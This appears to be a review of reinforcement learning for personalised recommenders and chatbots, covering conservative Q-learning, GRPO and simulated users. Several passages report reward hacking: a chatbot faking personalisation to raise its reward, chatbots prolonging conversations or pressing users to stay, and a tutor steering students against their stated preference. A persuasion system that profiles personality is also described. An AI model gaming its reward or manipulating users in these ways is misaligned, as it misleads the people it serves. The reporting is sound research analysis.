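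To address this bias, Matveev and colleagues (2026) built a music recommender that keeps the weights of several consecutive steps instead of one, which raised the expected reward in their offline tests. They also argue that newer recommenders that learn by trying out recommendations and scoring them with an existing ranking model, such as OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with that model and do not optimise long-term reward. If so, a system described as reinforcement learning may not account for long-term reward any better than the prediction model it replaced.

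The choice between policy gradients and Q-learning is not settled either. According to Rawat, the YouTube team avoided Q-learning because its target takes a maximum over millions of videos, most of which have little data, and because it can be unstable with neural networks. The team did not report a direct comparison of the two methods. Pinterest later made Q-learning work with a catalogue of 100 million items, but only by narrowing the candidates first.

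### Why rarely shown items look too good

*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveys recommenders trained entirely on logged data, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. This approach typically fails by overestimating the value of actions that rarely appear in the log.

Suppose 1,000 obscure songs each have a 10% chance of a like, and the log contains five plays of each. By luck, eight or nine of them will have at least three likes, giving them an estimated like rate of 60% or more. A popular song with 10,000 plays and a 30% chance of a like will have an estimate very close to 30%. A learner that picks the song with the highest estimate will therefore pick one of the lucky obscure songs.

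A system that learns online would play the song, get few likes and lower its estimate of the song's value. An offline system gets no such feedback, so the error remains, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The Q-learning update also spreads the error, because the inflated value enters the target for every state that leads to that song. With a neural network, songs that never appear in the log can also get inflated values.

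Conservative Q-learning lowers these values by adding a penalty to the usual training objective. The learner minimises:

κ × (average Q under the new policy − average Q under the old policy) + ½ × (target − Q)²

The penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of actions that the old policy took, and κ sets its strength. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough κ, the estimated value of the new policy as a whole is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The proof assumes that the old policy gave every action some probability. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high, particularly for actions common in the log.

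For a single state with a table of values, the penalty lowers each value by κ(w − 1), where w is the action's importance weight. In the earlier example, the old policy rarely opened with modest clips, so they had a weight of 8, while sensational clips had a weight of 0.22. With κ = 0.1, the value of a modest opening falls from 1.63 to 0.93 and that of a sensational one rises from 1 to 1.08. The learner then chooses the sensational clip, even though the original estimates were correct. With κ = 0.05, the modest opening still has the higher value, 1.28 compared with 1.04. The penalty depends on how rare an action was in the log, not on whether its estimate is accurate, so it can lower the value of a good item that was rarely shown as well as one that was overestimated by chance.

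Choosing κ well is therefore important, but hard to do from the log alone. Rawat reports that Meta's engineers compared four penalty strengths in a simulator when training a system to bid on behalf of advertisers, a related task though not personalisation. With a strength of 0.1, training was stable and the system beat the existing one. With 1.0 it hardly improved, and with 0.01 or no penalty its performance swung abruptly.

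Newer methods are designed to be less pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute each target from several consecutive logged steps, which keeps the estimates closer to the old policy's actual rewards. Their method outperformed one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of mostly robot-control tasks, but those tasks involve no users.

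For recommenders, the evidence for conservative Q-learning is mixed. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods in simulated sessions based on three datasets. On Yahoo's music data, conservative Q-learning earned a total reward of 62 per session, less than two simple bandits, which earned 67 and 64. It also trailed both on shopping data. On short videos it did slightly better than the bandits, at 2.0 against 1.7, but the paper's own method earned 14.1. That method trains an actor-critic learner against a user simulator and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator's predictions vary a lot. This is also conservative, but it targets uncertainty about the user's response more directly than a penalty on rarity does. The ranking might differ with live users.

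### From dialogue acts to whole replies

Older dialogue systems usually chose a dialogue act, which is the function of a turn, such as asking for a price range, confirming a date or suggesting a restaurant. A separate component then put the act into words. Q-learning suited these systems because they had only a few dozen acts to choose from.

When a language model is the policy, the action is often the whole reply. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 pieces, too many for any learner to search for the one with the highest value. A policy gradient avoids this search because it needs only the probability of the reply the model wrote, which is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

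The reward often comes from a reward model, because people can't rate every reply during training. Developers typically show people two replies to the same message and train the reward model to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% chance that they prefer A. Developers can instead train the reward model on users' behaviour, as Meta did with the heart reactions.

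Many developers then trained the chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. PPO's critic is typically another network about as large as the chatbot, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished reply, while the critic has to estimate a value for every piece of it.

### How GRPO compares replies

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for solving mathematics problems, does without the critic. For each message it goes through these steps:

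1. The model writes a group of different replies.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes the pieces of above-average replies more likely and those of below-average replies less likely.

If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The model learns to write more like the last reply and less like the first, while the middle two have no effect.

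Two safeguards limit each update. The algorithm clips the importance weight, which is the ratio of a piece's new probability to its old one. With a limit of 20%, the update gives no further credit for making a piece of a good reply more than 20% more likely. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to a reference version of itself, because the reward model may be unreliable on replies unlike those it was trained on. DeepSeek's researchers also tried retraining the reward model as the policy changed.

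Dropping the critic reduces the number of copies of the model's weights held in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). However, GRPO usually needs many more replies per message, and the DeepSeek team used 64.

With this method, the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same score, even if they are all terrible. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 give the last reply an advantage of 1.73, more than the best reply got in the previous example. Conversation has no correct answer to aim for, as mathematics does, so a difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model.

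Scoring one reply at a time also ignores its effect on later turns, as a bandit does. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, describe chatbots that please the user immediately but never find out what else interests them, so the conversation soon ends. In their method, a fine-tuned simulator plays the user and estimates the probability of leaving after each reply. The reward is 1 minus twice that probability, so a 10% chance of leaving gives 0.8 and a 50% chance gives 0. The simulated user becomes harder to please as training goes on.

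To look further ahead, the method continues the conversation from each candidate reply and combines the immediate reward with the average reward at the ends of these continuations. Following every branch would be impossible because four replies per turn lead to over a million branches by the tenth turn. Peng and colleagues therefore look further ahead early in a conversation, when finding a good topic matters most, and less far towards the end. Their method outperformed earlier ones on three sets of dialogues. They also warn that chatbots can learn to prolong a conversation by repeating pointless questions or pressing the user to stay. Their own reward increases with the simulated user's willingness to continue, so it discourages these tactics only if they reduce that willingness as much as they would a real person's.

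## How do systems take account of who the user is?

All these algorithms need data, so a designer who wants to personalise must decide whose data each learner gets. The three basic structures are a separate learner for every user, one learner for everyone whose state includes the user's traits, and one learner for each group of similar users.

### Separate, shared and grouped learners

Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot 20 times. A learner for one person gets 20 data points, a learner for a group of 100 gets 2,000, and a learner shared by everyone gets 20,000. If people like short replies 30% of the time and their responses are independent, a learner's estimate of that rate is typically off by about 10 percentage points with 20 responses, 1 point with 2,000 and 0.3 points with 20,000. The shared learner's estimate is the most precise, but it is an average over everyone and may not describe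 any one person.

Real projects can collect little data from each person. HeartSteps, a study that used phone messages to encourage walking, took 42 days to collect 210 data points per person, according to *Group-driven Reinforcement Learning for Personalized mHealth Intervention* (2017). By contrast, the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to master Go, as den Hengst (2023) notes in *Learning to Behave*. *A clustering-based reinforcement learning approach for tailored personalization of e-Health interventions* (2018) explains that it groups users because people won't sit through so many poor choices.

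The best number of users to share a learner may change as data accumulate. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) discusses this for Oralytics, an oral-health study with about 72 expected participants. A single shared learner may do better early on, when there is little data about each person, and separate learners may do better later. The designers considered groups of four as a compromise. Chatbot developers face the same choice with reward models. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes one reward model per cluster of users, because it considers a model for each user impractical and a single model for everybody suboptimal.

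### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when other people's data make a system worse for a given user. Suppose half of a tutoring chatbot's pupils value proofs at 0.9 and worked examples at 0, the other half have the opposite tastes, and everyone values a mixture at 0.6. Proofs and worked examples then both average 0.45, so a shared learner that has no information about the pupils gives everyone the mixture. Every pupil gets 0.6 instead of the 0.9 their preferred format would provide, and more data would only increase the learner's confidence in its choice.

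A system can take account of a user trait by including it in the state or by training a separate learner for each group. But with separate learners, each has to learn what works for everybody from its own group's data alone. *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users* (2026) describes an alternative that weights other users' data by how similar those users are. In earlier dialogue research, even data from dissimilar users improved results when given a low weight, because it covered situations that the similar users had never reached.

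*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) compares several structures on simulated students. Each student asks a tutoring chatbot 24 questions. For each question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one. Each method is scored below on a scale where 0% matches random choices and 100% matches the best possible pair of styles.

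| Method | Eight student profiles | 350 mixtures of traits | 350 mixtures with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learner for each student | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| All students' choices pooled | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Groups of similar students | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| Shared starting point, then individual learning | 48 | 44 | 46 |

Learning separately for each student worked better than pooling or grouping students when they came from eight distinct profiles, but worse than both when they were mixtures of common traits. The comparison is not entirely fair because the pooled method also ignores which question the student asked, and the grouping method was designed for users who return. The last row shows the team's own method, which starts with a model of earlier students' preferences and then learns from each new student's choices.

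In a separate simulation whose users had nothing in common, sharing data this way increased losses by 13% compared with learning about each user alone. Puech and colleagues added a gate that uses the shared model only if it has predicted earlier users' choices better than the individual learners did. With the gate, losses were within 1% of those from learning alone. Sharing did no measurable harm in a second test, where the researchers scrambled the style labels for each student, so negative transfer is not inevitable even when users' preferences don't match.

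A language model simulated all the students. Two of the paper's authors judged 204 comparisons using the same written profiles. The model's judgments matched theirs 73–74% of the time, and the two authors agreed with each other 70% of the time. This suggests that the model applies a profile much as the authors do, but it isn't evidence that real students with those characteristics would make the same choices.

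### When the system is told the traits

The simplest way to obtain traits is to ask for them in advance or take them from an existing record, such as a bank's list of a customer's products. Den Hengst, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialogue Management*, tested what a dialogue system gains from knowing one trait, whether the user is a layperson or an expert. Experts can state requirements about any feature of a product, whereas laypeople can do so for only some features. The system recommends restaurants, laptops or financial products, and receives a reward of 20 for a suitable recommendation, minus 1 for every turn.

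The researchers trained four algorithms on 4,000 simulated dialogues each and tested them in 24 combinations of product type and conditions. These are the average rewards:

| Algorithm | No traits | Trait in the state | One learner per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 7.28 | 7.09 | 6.35 |
| GP-SARSA (a data-efficient value-based method) | 5.54 | 5.38 | 6.03 |
| eNAC (a policy-gradient method) | 2.57 | 3.49 | 4.52 |
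| A2C (an actor-critic method) | 2.51 | 2.34 | 1.54 |

Adding the trait to the state improved only one of the four algorithms, and using separate learners improved two. A deep Q-network that was not given the trait had the best average. A hand-written policy scored 6.12.

The detailed results suggest that the amount of data mattered. With two equally common groups, each separate learner had only about 2,000 dialogues. In the easiest setting, where the system understood every word and built-in rules hid unhelpful actions, splitting the users raised the deep Q-network's average from 7.4 to 9.9. Without those rules, the learner had to consider every action, and splitting the users lowered the average from 9.6 to 6.6.

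No real users took part. They were simulated by a program with adjustable rules, whose general behaviour was informed by data from real conversations. To set the differences between laypeople and experts, the researchers consulted specialists for financial products and made their own choices elsewhere.

Chatbots can receive richer user traits as a written profile. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) first trained a chatbot with an ordinary reward model. The chatbot learned to fake personalisation by adding notes saying that its answer took the user's background into account, which raised its reward without improving the answer much.

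One system uses a replacement reward model that writes a critique before it scores a reply. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for personalisation (40%), helpfulness (35%) and naturalness (25%). The chatbot then revises its reply using the critique, and training uses both versions. For example, the reward model wrote a negative critique of a restaurant recommendation that addressed the user by name, mentioned the user's Tesla and compared the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of a servo motor.

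A language-model judge compared the chatbot's replies with GPT-4o's, and the win rates were corrected for length. The smaller of two models won 53% of the time with ordinary PPO and 64% with the new method. In a separate comparison, the new reward model raised the win rate from 52% to 60% and cut the average reply from 995 to 409 tokens, and the revisions added another 4–5 points. Training used single replies, so it needed no simulated user. Three human experts agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another, but they rated replies personalised to written profiles, and nobody rated replies personalised to themselves.

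### Inferring traits, and getting them wrong

Most people don't fill in a profile, so systems often guess traits from what users have said or done. Wrong guesses can make personalisation worse than treating everyone alike. Suppose a reply in the right style is worth 1, one in the wrong style is worth 0.2, and a neutral reply is worth 0.7 to everybody. If the system guesses correctly 60% of the time, personalised replies are worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, slightly less than the neutral reply. Personalised replies are better on average only if more than 62.5% of the guesses are right.

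A system trained on guesses about users that are as unreliable as those it will get in use could learn not to depend on them and use a neutral style instead. The risk of relying too heavily on guesses is greater when the traits are more accurate in training than in use. Den Hengst and colleagues gave their system each user's group with complete certainty, so it would rely too heavily on guesses if a company deployed it with guessed expertise.

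Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, trained a system on simulated users whose messages contain typing errors, missing details and contradictions. The system infers a profile from past conversations and uses it to rewrite the user's next request before it reaches a chatbot. The reward depends on the profile's accuracy and on whether a language-model judge prefers the resulting answer. In a comparison with other methods, with a language model as scorer, the average personalisation score rose from 5.41 to 7.20, while task completion fell slightly, from 8.48 to 8.26.

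*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a system that tries to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children and infers their traits anew at every turn. The traits include personality, moral values and demographics, and come from questionnaires completed by participants in 1,017 earlier conversations between people. The system represents them as 81 numbers, one for each of 25 numerical traits and eight for each of seven categorical traits. A small network estimates all 81 from the latest exchange, and a deep Q-network uses them to choose among 27 persuasive strategies, such as a logical appeal or praise.

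The reward weights agreeing to donate and the donation amount at 0.4 each, and subtracts a penalty weighted at 0.2 for a change of mind. Three further networks predict these outcomes from the text. In 240 simulated dialogues, versions of the system with personality estimates generally earned more predicted reward than versions without them.

This is weak evidence that knowing someone's personality makes persuasion work better. The predictors explained about 16% of the variation in donations, 6% in changes of mind and 1% in agreement. The personality estimates also left much of the variation between people unexplained. Mistral, a language model, played the person being persuaded without a fixed personality, so the estimates had no true profile to match in these dialogues. In one published example, the simulated person is asked how much to give and replies "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you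 today?", as if it were the fundraiser. No real person talked to the trained system. If the system did work on people, the same estimates could also help it find those who are easiest to pressure, a risk that a later section examines.

### Rewarding a chatbot for finding out

A system can also learn a user's traits by asking questions, which the extra reward in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* is meant to encourage. In the main experiment, a chatbot teaches simulated students who each have one of two learning styles, hands-on activities or stories (elsewhere the paper describes the second style as lectures).

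The chatbot's belief is a probability for each type of student. If it starts at 50% for each of two types, and the student's next message is three times as likely from someone who prefers stories as from the other type, Bayes' rule raises the probability of stories to 75%. If the student does prefer stories, the extra reward for the turn is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. In the experiment, a language model estimated these probabilities from the conversation.

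When the reward is the increase in probability instead of its level, extra turns earn the chatbot nothing once it knows the student's type, because the increases always add up to the final probability minus the initial one. The researchers also tried rewarding how far the probability was above 50% at every turn. A chatbot that stayed at 75% could then earn 0.25 each turn, and it learned to prolong conversations.

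The evaluation used a fine-tuned simulator in place of real students, and another language model compared the conversations. The chatbot rewarded for increases in probability beat the standard version 75% of the time on personalisation, but only 40% of the time on conversation quality. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won 74% of the comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on quality, so personalisation could improve without lowering quality.

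Another version of the chatbot earned reward for being certain about the student's type, whether or not it was right. It did best with hands-on students and worst with those who preferred stories. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot steering conversations so that every student appeared to be hands-on. In one example, a student asks for stories and the chatbot insists on activities.

The safer reward depends on knowing the student's true type. A simulator can supply this because its designers assigned the type, but a live system usually can't. To continue this training with real users, a company would have to ask them for their traits or rely on its own guesses, and relying on guesses could bring back the steering.

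### Is the personalisation real?

A policy can have a user's traits in its state and still treat everyone much the same. Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (2022), in *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, found that policy-gradient learners tend to favour a few actions for all users during training. A reward from one user makes an action more likely for similar users too, so early successes can make the policy less likely to choose actions that would suit other people. In a simple test with handwritten digits in place of users, a policy-gradient learner almost never guessed 2, 7 or 8 for most of its training. A Q-learning system did not have this problem but took about as long to learn the task, so a chart of average reward would not have shown the difference.

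The opposite mistake is to mistake chance for personalisation. Many learning algorithms choose partly at random, and chance results early on can lead one to settle into a pattern that looks tailored to its user. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to a later HeartSteps trial of 91 people with high blood pressure. Each person had a separate algorithm, based on Thompson sampling and starting from the results of a pilot study, that decided five times a day whether to send them a message suggesting some activity. The reward was the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes.

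The researchers looked for people for whom the algorithm predicted a benefit from messages on at least 90% of days, or on at most 10%. Of the 63 people with enough data, 18 met this criterion. The test then went as follows:

1. Fit a model of how each person's steps depended on the situation and on the messages.
2. Remove the effect of the messages from the model, so that sending one makes no difference.
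3. Rerun the original algorithm on these simulated people 500 times, keeping most of the recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in steps.
4. Count how many people appear to have a personalised policy in each rerun.

About 20% of the reruns produced a count more extreme than 18, even though there was nothing to learn. A count of 18 is therefore poor evidence of personalisation.

Splitting the total gives a different result. In the real trial, the algorithm consistently predicted a benefit for 17 people and no benefit for one. All 500 reruns had fewer than 17 people in the first group and more than one in the second. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the algorithm probably learned that messages helped many people. Thirteen of the 18 people also had individual patterns that rarely or never appeared in their own reruns. But if messages nearly always help these people, always sending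 them might work as well as a personalised policy. The analysis also did not test whether people walked more than they would have without personalisation.

There is better evidence that the algorithm adapted to circumstances. For 39 of 60 people, its predictions consistently depended on whether their activity at that time of day had recently been unusually variable, far more people than in any rerun where variability made no difference. Being at home or work rather than elsewhere also mattered for more people than chance would explain, though only 12 had enough data for that test. App use mattered consistently for only four of 43 people, fewer than in reruns where it had no effect, although the designers had expected it to be informative.

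## How are the users of recommenders simulated, and how well do the simulations match real behaviour?

The HeartSteps researchers could rerun their algorithm 500 times because they had a model of how each person would respond. Developers of recommenders want to do the same on a larger scale, with simulated users who click, skip, change their tastes and leave. In *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*, Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that about 27% of papers at leading recommender conferences from 2017 to 2021 used or discussed simulation or synthetic data. They also criticise the field's lack of common standards for validating simulators.

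### The parts of a simulated user

Many designers of simulated users start from RecSim, a toolkit that Google released in 2019. According to *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the designer specifies how to generate users, how to describe items, how a user responds to an item, and how the response changes the user. Designers also need a rule for when a user leaves. In *A Load Balanced Recommendation Approach* (2021), each user has a budget, and consuming an item can restore part of it.

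A session under rules of this kind, with invented numbers, could go as follows:

1. **Taste.** The simulator creates a user with an interest of 0.6 in cooking and −0.2 in news, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ten minutes to spend.
2. **Choice.** The recommender shows one clip of each kind. The chance of each choice is proportional to e raised to the user's interest, and ignoring both clips counts as a choice with an interest of 0. The user picks cooking with a probability of 50%, news with 22.5% and neither with 27.5%.
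3. **Change.** The user picks cooking. Interest in cooking then rises by 0.1 with a probability of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80%, and otherwise falls by 0.1. Here it rises to 0.7.
4. **Leaving.** The clip uses up four minutes, but it was good, so the user gets one minute back and has seven left. The session ends when the budget runs out.

At the next request the chance of picking cooking is 52.5%.

Under the rule in step 3, strong interests tend to get stronger. An interest of 0.6 grows by 0.06 per clip on average, so a sequential learner will learn to keep showing people what they already like. *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of the opposite rule, in which a shopper's interest in a category may fall after they interact with it. A learner trained under that rule would learn to vary its recommendations. In both cases, the learned behaviour would only reflect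 the designer's assumption about how interests change.

*RecSim NG* (2021), which describes RecSim's successor, includes an example in which simulated users choose items close to their interests and learn an item's quality only after consuming it. Researchers can use this setup to study clickbait, which a simulator cannot represent if its users know every item's quality in advance.

### What hand-written simulators are good for

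RecoGym, another simulator with hand-written rules, comes from the advertising company Criteo. Rohde, Bonner and colleagues (2018) say in *RecoGym* that they built it because engineers kept finding that improvements measured on logs did not carry over to live systems. In some sessions its simulated shoppers browse products, and in others they see recommendations on other websites. The reward is a click. Experimenters can adjust how closely browsing is related to clicking and how much earlier exposure to advertisements affects the click rate (*Recommendation System-based Upper Confidence Bound for Online Advertising*, 2019).

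The usual criticism of hand-written simulated users is that they are too simple. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this criticism of RecSim, and adds that designers without enough data can't set the initial mix of users and items accurately. Researchers still write simulators by hand, partly because doing so lets them study arrangements that don't exist yet. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, adapts RecSim's design so that simulated consumers can choose between competing recommendation algorithms.

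In *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, a position paper mostly from Criteo, Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) distinguish two uses of simulation. The first is a sanity check of whether a learning method can find the pattern in a world whose rules are known. If it can, developers go on to train it on real logs. The second is to forecast how particular recommenders would perform and deploy the best one directly. Hand-written rules are adequate for a sanity check, but for a forecast, Aouali and colleagues ask, "How do you know the simulator is good enough?"

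### Simulators learned from logs

Developers who want forecasts usually fit the simulator to recorded behaviour, though some fit only part of the simulator. For example, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) trains its model of users' choices on a real dataset, then adds a rule that users pick from the recommended list with a preset probability and otherwise from a wider range of items.

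In *RL4RS*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2021) learned a whole simulator from purchases in a game by the Chinese company NetEase. The game's shop shows nine items in three rows, and a row unlocks only when the player has bought everything in the row before it. The simulator predicts which items on a page a player will buy. They represented leaving by extending every session to the same length with pages on which the player buys nothing, so a player who has left looks the same as one who stays without buying anything.

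Given one item that a player had bought and one that they hadn't, the best version ranked the bought item higher about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for an adversarial user model. In adversarial training, one network generates behaviour while another tries to tell it from real behaviour, and the first improves until the second can't easily tell them apart.

The simulator was much worse at predicting rewards. Its typical error was 36 points per page, while the average page earned 92. Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out across the dataset, but a learner will tend to find the pages that the simulator overrates, just as an offline learner tends to pick obscure songs that scored well by chance.

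Even so, the simulator ranked policies correctly. In a month-long A/B test, Wang and colleagues compared three policies trained in the simulator with the existing prediction-based recommender. PPO produced the highest sales, followed by A2C, a deep Q-network and the existing system, the same order as in simulation. The two rankings of four systems would match by chance only one time in 24. However, the sizes of the differences did not match. PPO earned 41% more reward than the deep Q-network in simulation but produced only 8–12% more sales in the live test (the paper's table and text give different figures).

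### How a biased log makes simulated users too easy to please

A learned simulator also reproduces the biases in the log it learns from. People mostly rate things they expect to like. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) shows this with Yahoo's music data. Five-star ratings made up 24.6% of the total when listeners chose what to rate, but only 2.6% when Yahoo asked them to rate randomly selected songs. Popular items are also overrepresented in logs. If a simulator treats the recorded ratings as typical, its users will click too readily on almost anything.

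The correction resembles an importance weight: it weights each rating by the inverse of its probability of being in the log. Suppose 10 out of 100 listeners would give a song five stars and 90 would give it one. Half of those who love it leave a rating, but only a tenth of the others do, so the log has five 5s and nine 1s. The plain average is 2.4, but the true average is 1.4. If each 5 counts twice and each 1 counts ten times, the log represents ten 5s and ninety 1s, and the average is correct. In practice, developers have to estimate these probabilities.

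Huang and colleagues built one simulator with this correction and one without. On Yahoo's randomly selected songs, the correction raised the accuracy of predicted clicks and skips from 76% to 89%. On a smaller dataset about coats, accuracy was 83% with or without it. Because real clicks are rare, accuracy can be high even for a poor simulator. In the team's synthetic data, where five-star ratings are as rare as among Yahoo's random songs, only 8.8% of ratings are high enough to count as a click. On that data, a simulator whose users never clicked would be right 91.2% of the time, slightly more often than the corrected one (90.1%).

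A better test is whether the correction leads to better policies. The researchers trained a deep Q-network in the corrected simulator and another in the uncorrected one, then tested both in a third simulator built from ratings of randomly selected items. The policy in the uncorrected simulator collected more clicks during training, but the policy from the corrected simulator usually did better in the third. The exception was a test on Yahoo's data in which the policies could recommend only songs the user had actually rated, and which showed no clear difference. With synthetic logs that had little bias, the correction made policies slightly worse over ten recommendations, probably because large weights add noise.

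### Comparisons with past live tests

Companies can check a simulator against A/B tests they have already run. The largest such comparison concerns a news feed at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *MBCAL*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2019) trained a simulator to predict how long a reader would spend on each article, given what they had read before. They compared its predictions with the results of more than 400 past A/B tests and found a correlation above 0.90 for outcomes such as total clicks or reading time per session.

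This is encouraging, but the paper describes it in only two sentences and does not specify whether the correlation is for the difference between the two versions in each test or for the total under each version. Totals could vary for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as the type of reader, so a simulator could predict them well but still be poor at picking the better version. Correlation also ignores scale, so a simulator that doubled every effect could still have a correlation of 1.

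The comparison validates the simulator, not MBCAL, the learning method the paper introduces. MBCAL earned 41% more reward on the news feed than a prediction-based recommender, but only in simulation. Every simulated session lasted exactly 20 articles, so no policy could gain by keeping readers or lose by driving them away. Wang and colleagues did try to stop learners from exploiting the simulator's quirks, by giving it information the learners didn't have and a different type of neural network.

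Google's study of new YouTube Music users is much more detailed. Hsu and colleagues fitted their simulator to people who had picked artists on the welcome screen and gone on to use the service, and treated their later listening as a record of their true tastes. The simulator generates a new user with a location, a device and a list of favourite artists. For each artist on the screen, it predicts whether the user selects the artist and whether they carry on or leave. The simulated users went through the real product's software instead of a copy.

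The team used the simulator, which had learned only from the previous policy's data, to predict the effect of a new policy that favours artists the user is likely to select. The results below are changes relative to the previous policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 simulated | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
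| Live test before launch | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the results after launch than the live test did, mainly because the live test was too small to measure such slight changes. The figures after launch compare users before and after the change, so they are reliable only if nothing else changed in the meantime. The gain in selections could also be zero.

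Hsu and colleagues next used the simulator to decide what to test. They used it to choose the best of three variants, with a predicted 1.15% rise in the selection rate. The rise in the live test was 2.06%. They also simulated nine settings that trade off likely selections against variety, three of which had been compared in a large live test. The simulator ranked these three by selections in the same order as the large test, and only one of three smaller live tests gave that order. But a random ranking of three settings would be correct one time in six, and the top two were almost tied in the large test (0.79% and 0.75%). The simulator's ranking by number of artists viewed was wrong.

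The study covered one screen, on mobile devices only, and two short-term outcomes. It did not test whether the simulator could predict how much people listen afterwards or whether they keep using the service.

### Language models as shoppers

Since about 2025, many researchers have replaced the fitted model with a language model. They give it a description of a customer, show it a page, and ask what the customer would do. The language model needs no log of responses to the product being tested, which makes it attractive for trying out new designs.

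Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, used AI agents to predict the results of 67 past marketing experiments at a large online retailer. For each experiment, 1,000 agents played the role of customers, each based on a real customer who had taken part. The agents got the direction of the effect right in 70% of the experiments. But always guessing that the new version would win was right 57% of the time, and the real experiments were so noisy that repeating one would give the same direction only 69% of the time. The agents also leaned towards positive predictions, which helped their accuracy because most of the real results were positive. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the agents can tell good changes from bad ones.

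The predicted effects were also several times too large. To correct this, the researchers had the simulators predict customers' behaviour before each experiment, compared the predictions with the records, and adjusted later predictions accordingly. On 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. But most real effects were small, so shrinking the predictions towards zero would greatly reduce the error even if their direction were random.

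Another team at Amazon got somewhat better results. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of 20 that measured subscriptions. They had left out tests with ambiguous results, more than half of the original set, so the remaining ones were probably easier to predict.

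Accuracy depended heavily on how the simulated customers rated the versions. When each saw and rated only one version, as a real customer would see only one, accuracy was 40% for clicks and 45% for subscriptions, no better than chance. It reached 75% for clicks and 80% for subscriptions only when each simulated customer rated both versions side by side. Benomar and colleagues chose this format using the same 40 tests, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Descriptions based on very active customers also predicted clicks better than descriptions of a representative sample (75% against 60%), a difference of only three tests.

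In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain real users' recorded choices. They also gave each simulated user a daily schedule that includes a place, a mood and a budget, so a user might look for food after work when tired and short of time. On 55 past A/B tests at a food platform, the simulator's predictions of how many pages people visit correlated more closely with the real results than those of earlier simulators. This tests only how well the simulator predicts behaviour, because people who visit more pages are not necessarily more satisfied.

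The team then used the simulator to choose settings for a real recommender. After deployment with these settings, the average satisfaction score was 4.24, compared with 3.82 for the original settings and 3.86 for settings chosen with a standard ranking measure. The results table has no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to chance.

A simulation can get totals right without predicting individuals accurately. In *AlignUSER* (2026), from the same team, GPT-4.1 reproduced a shopper's exact next action only 22% of the time, and removing the description of the shopper made no difference. Newer models may do better. Errors about individuals matter little when comparing two recommenders if they average out, but a personalised policy depends on differences between individuals.

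### When a new policy leaves the log behind

Past A/B tests compared versions a company already considered reasonable. A reinforcement learner searches more widely and may find a policy that puts users in situations no earlier version did.

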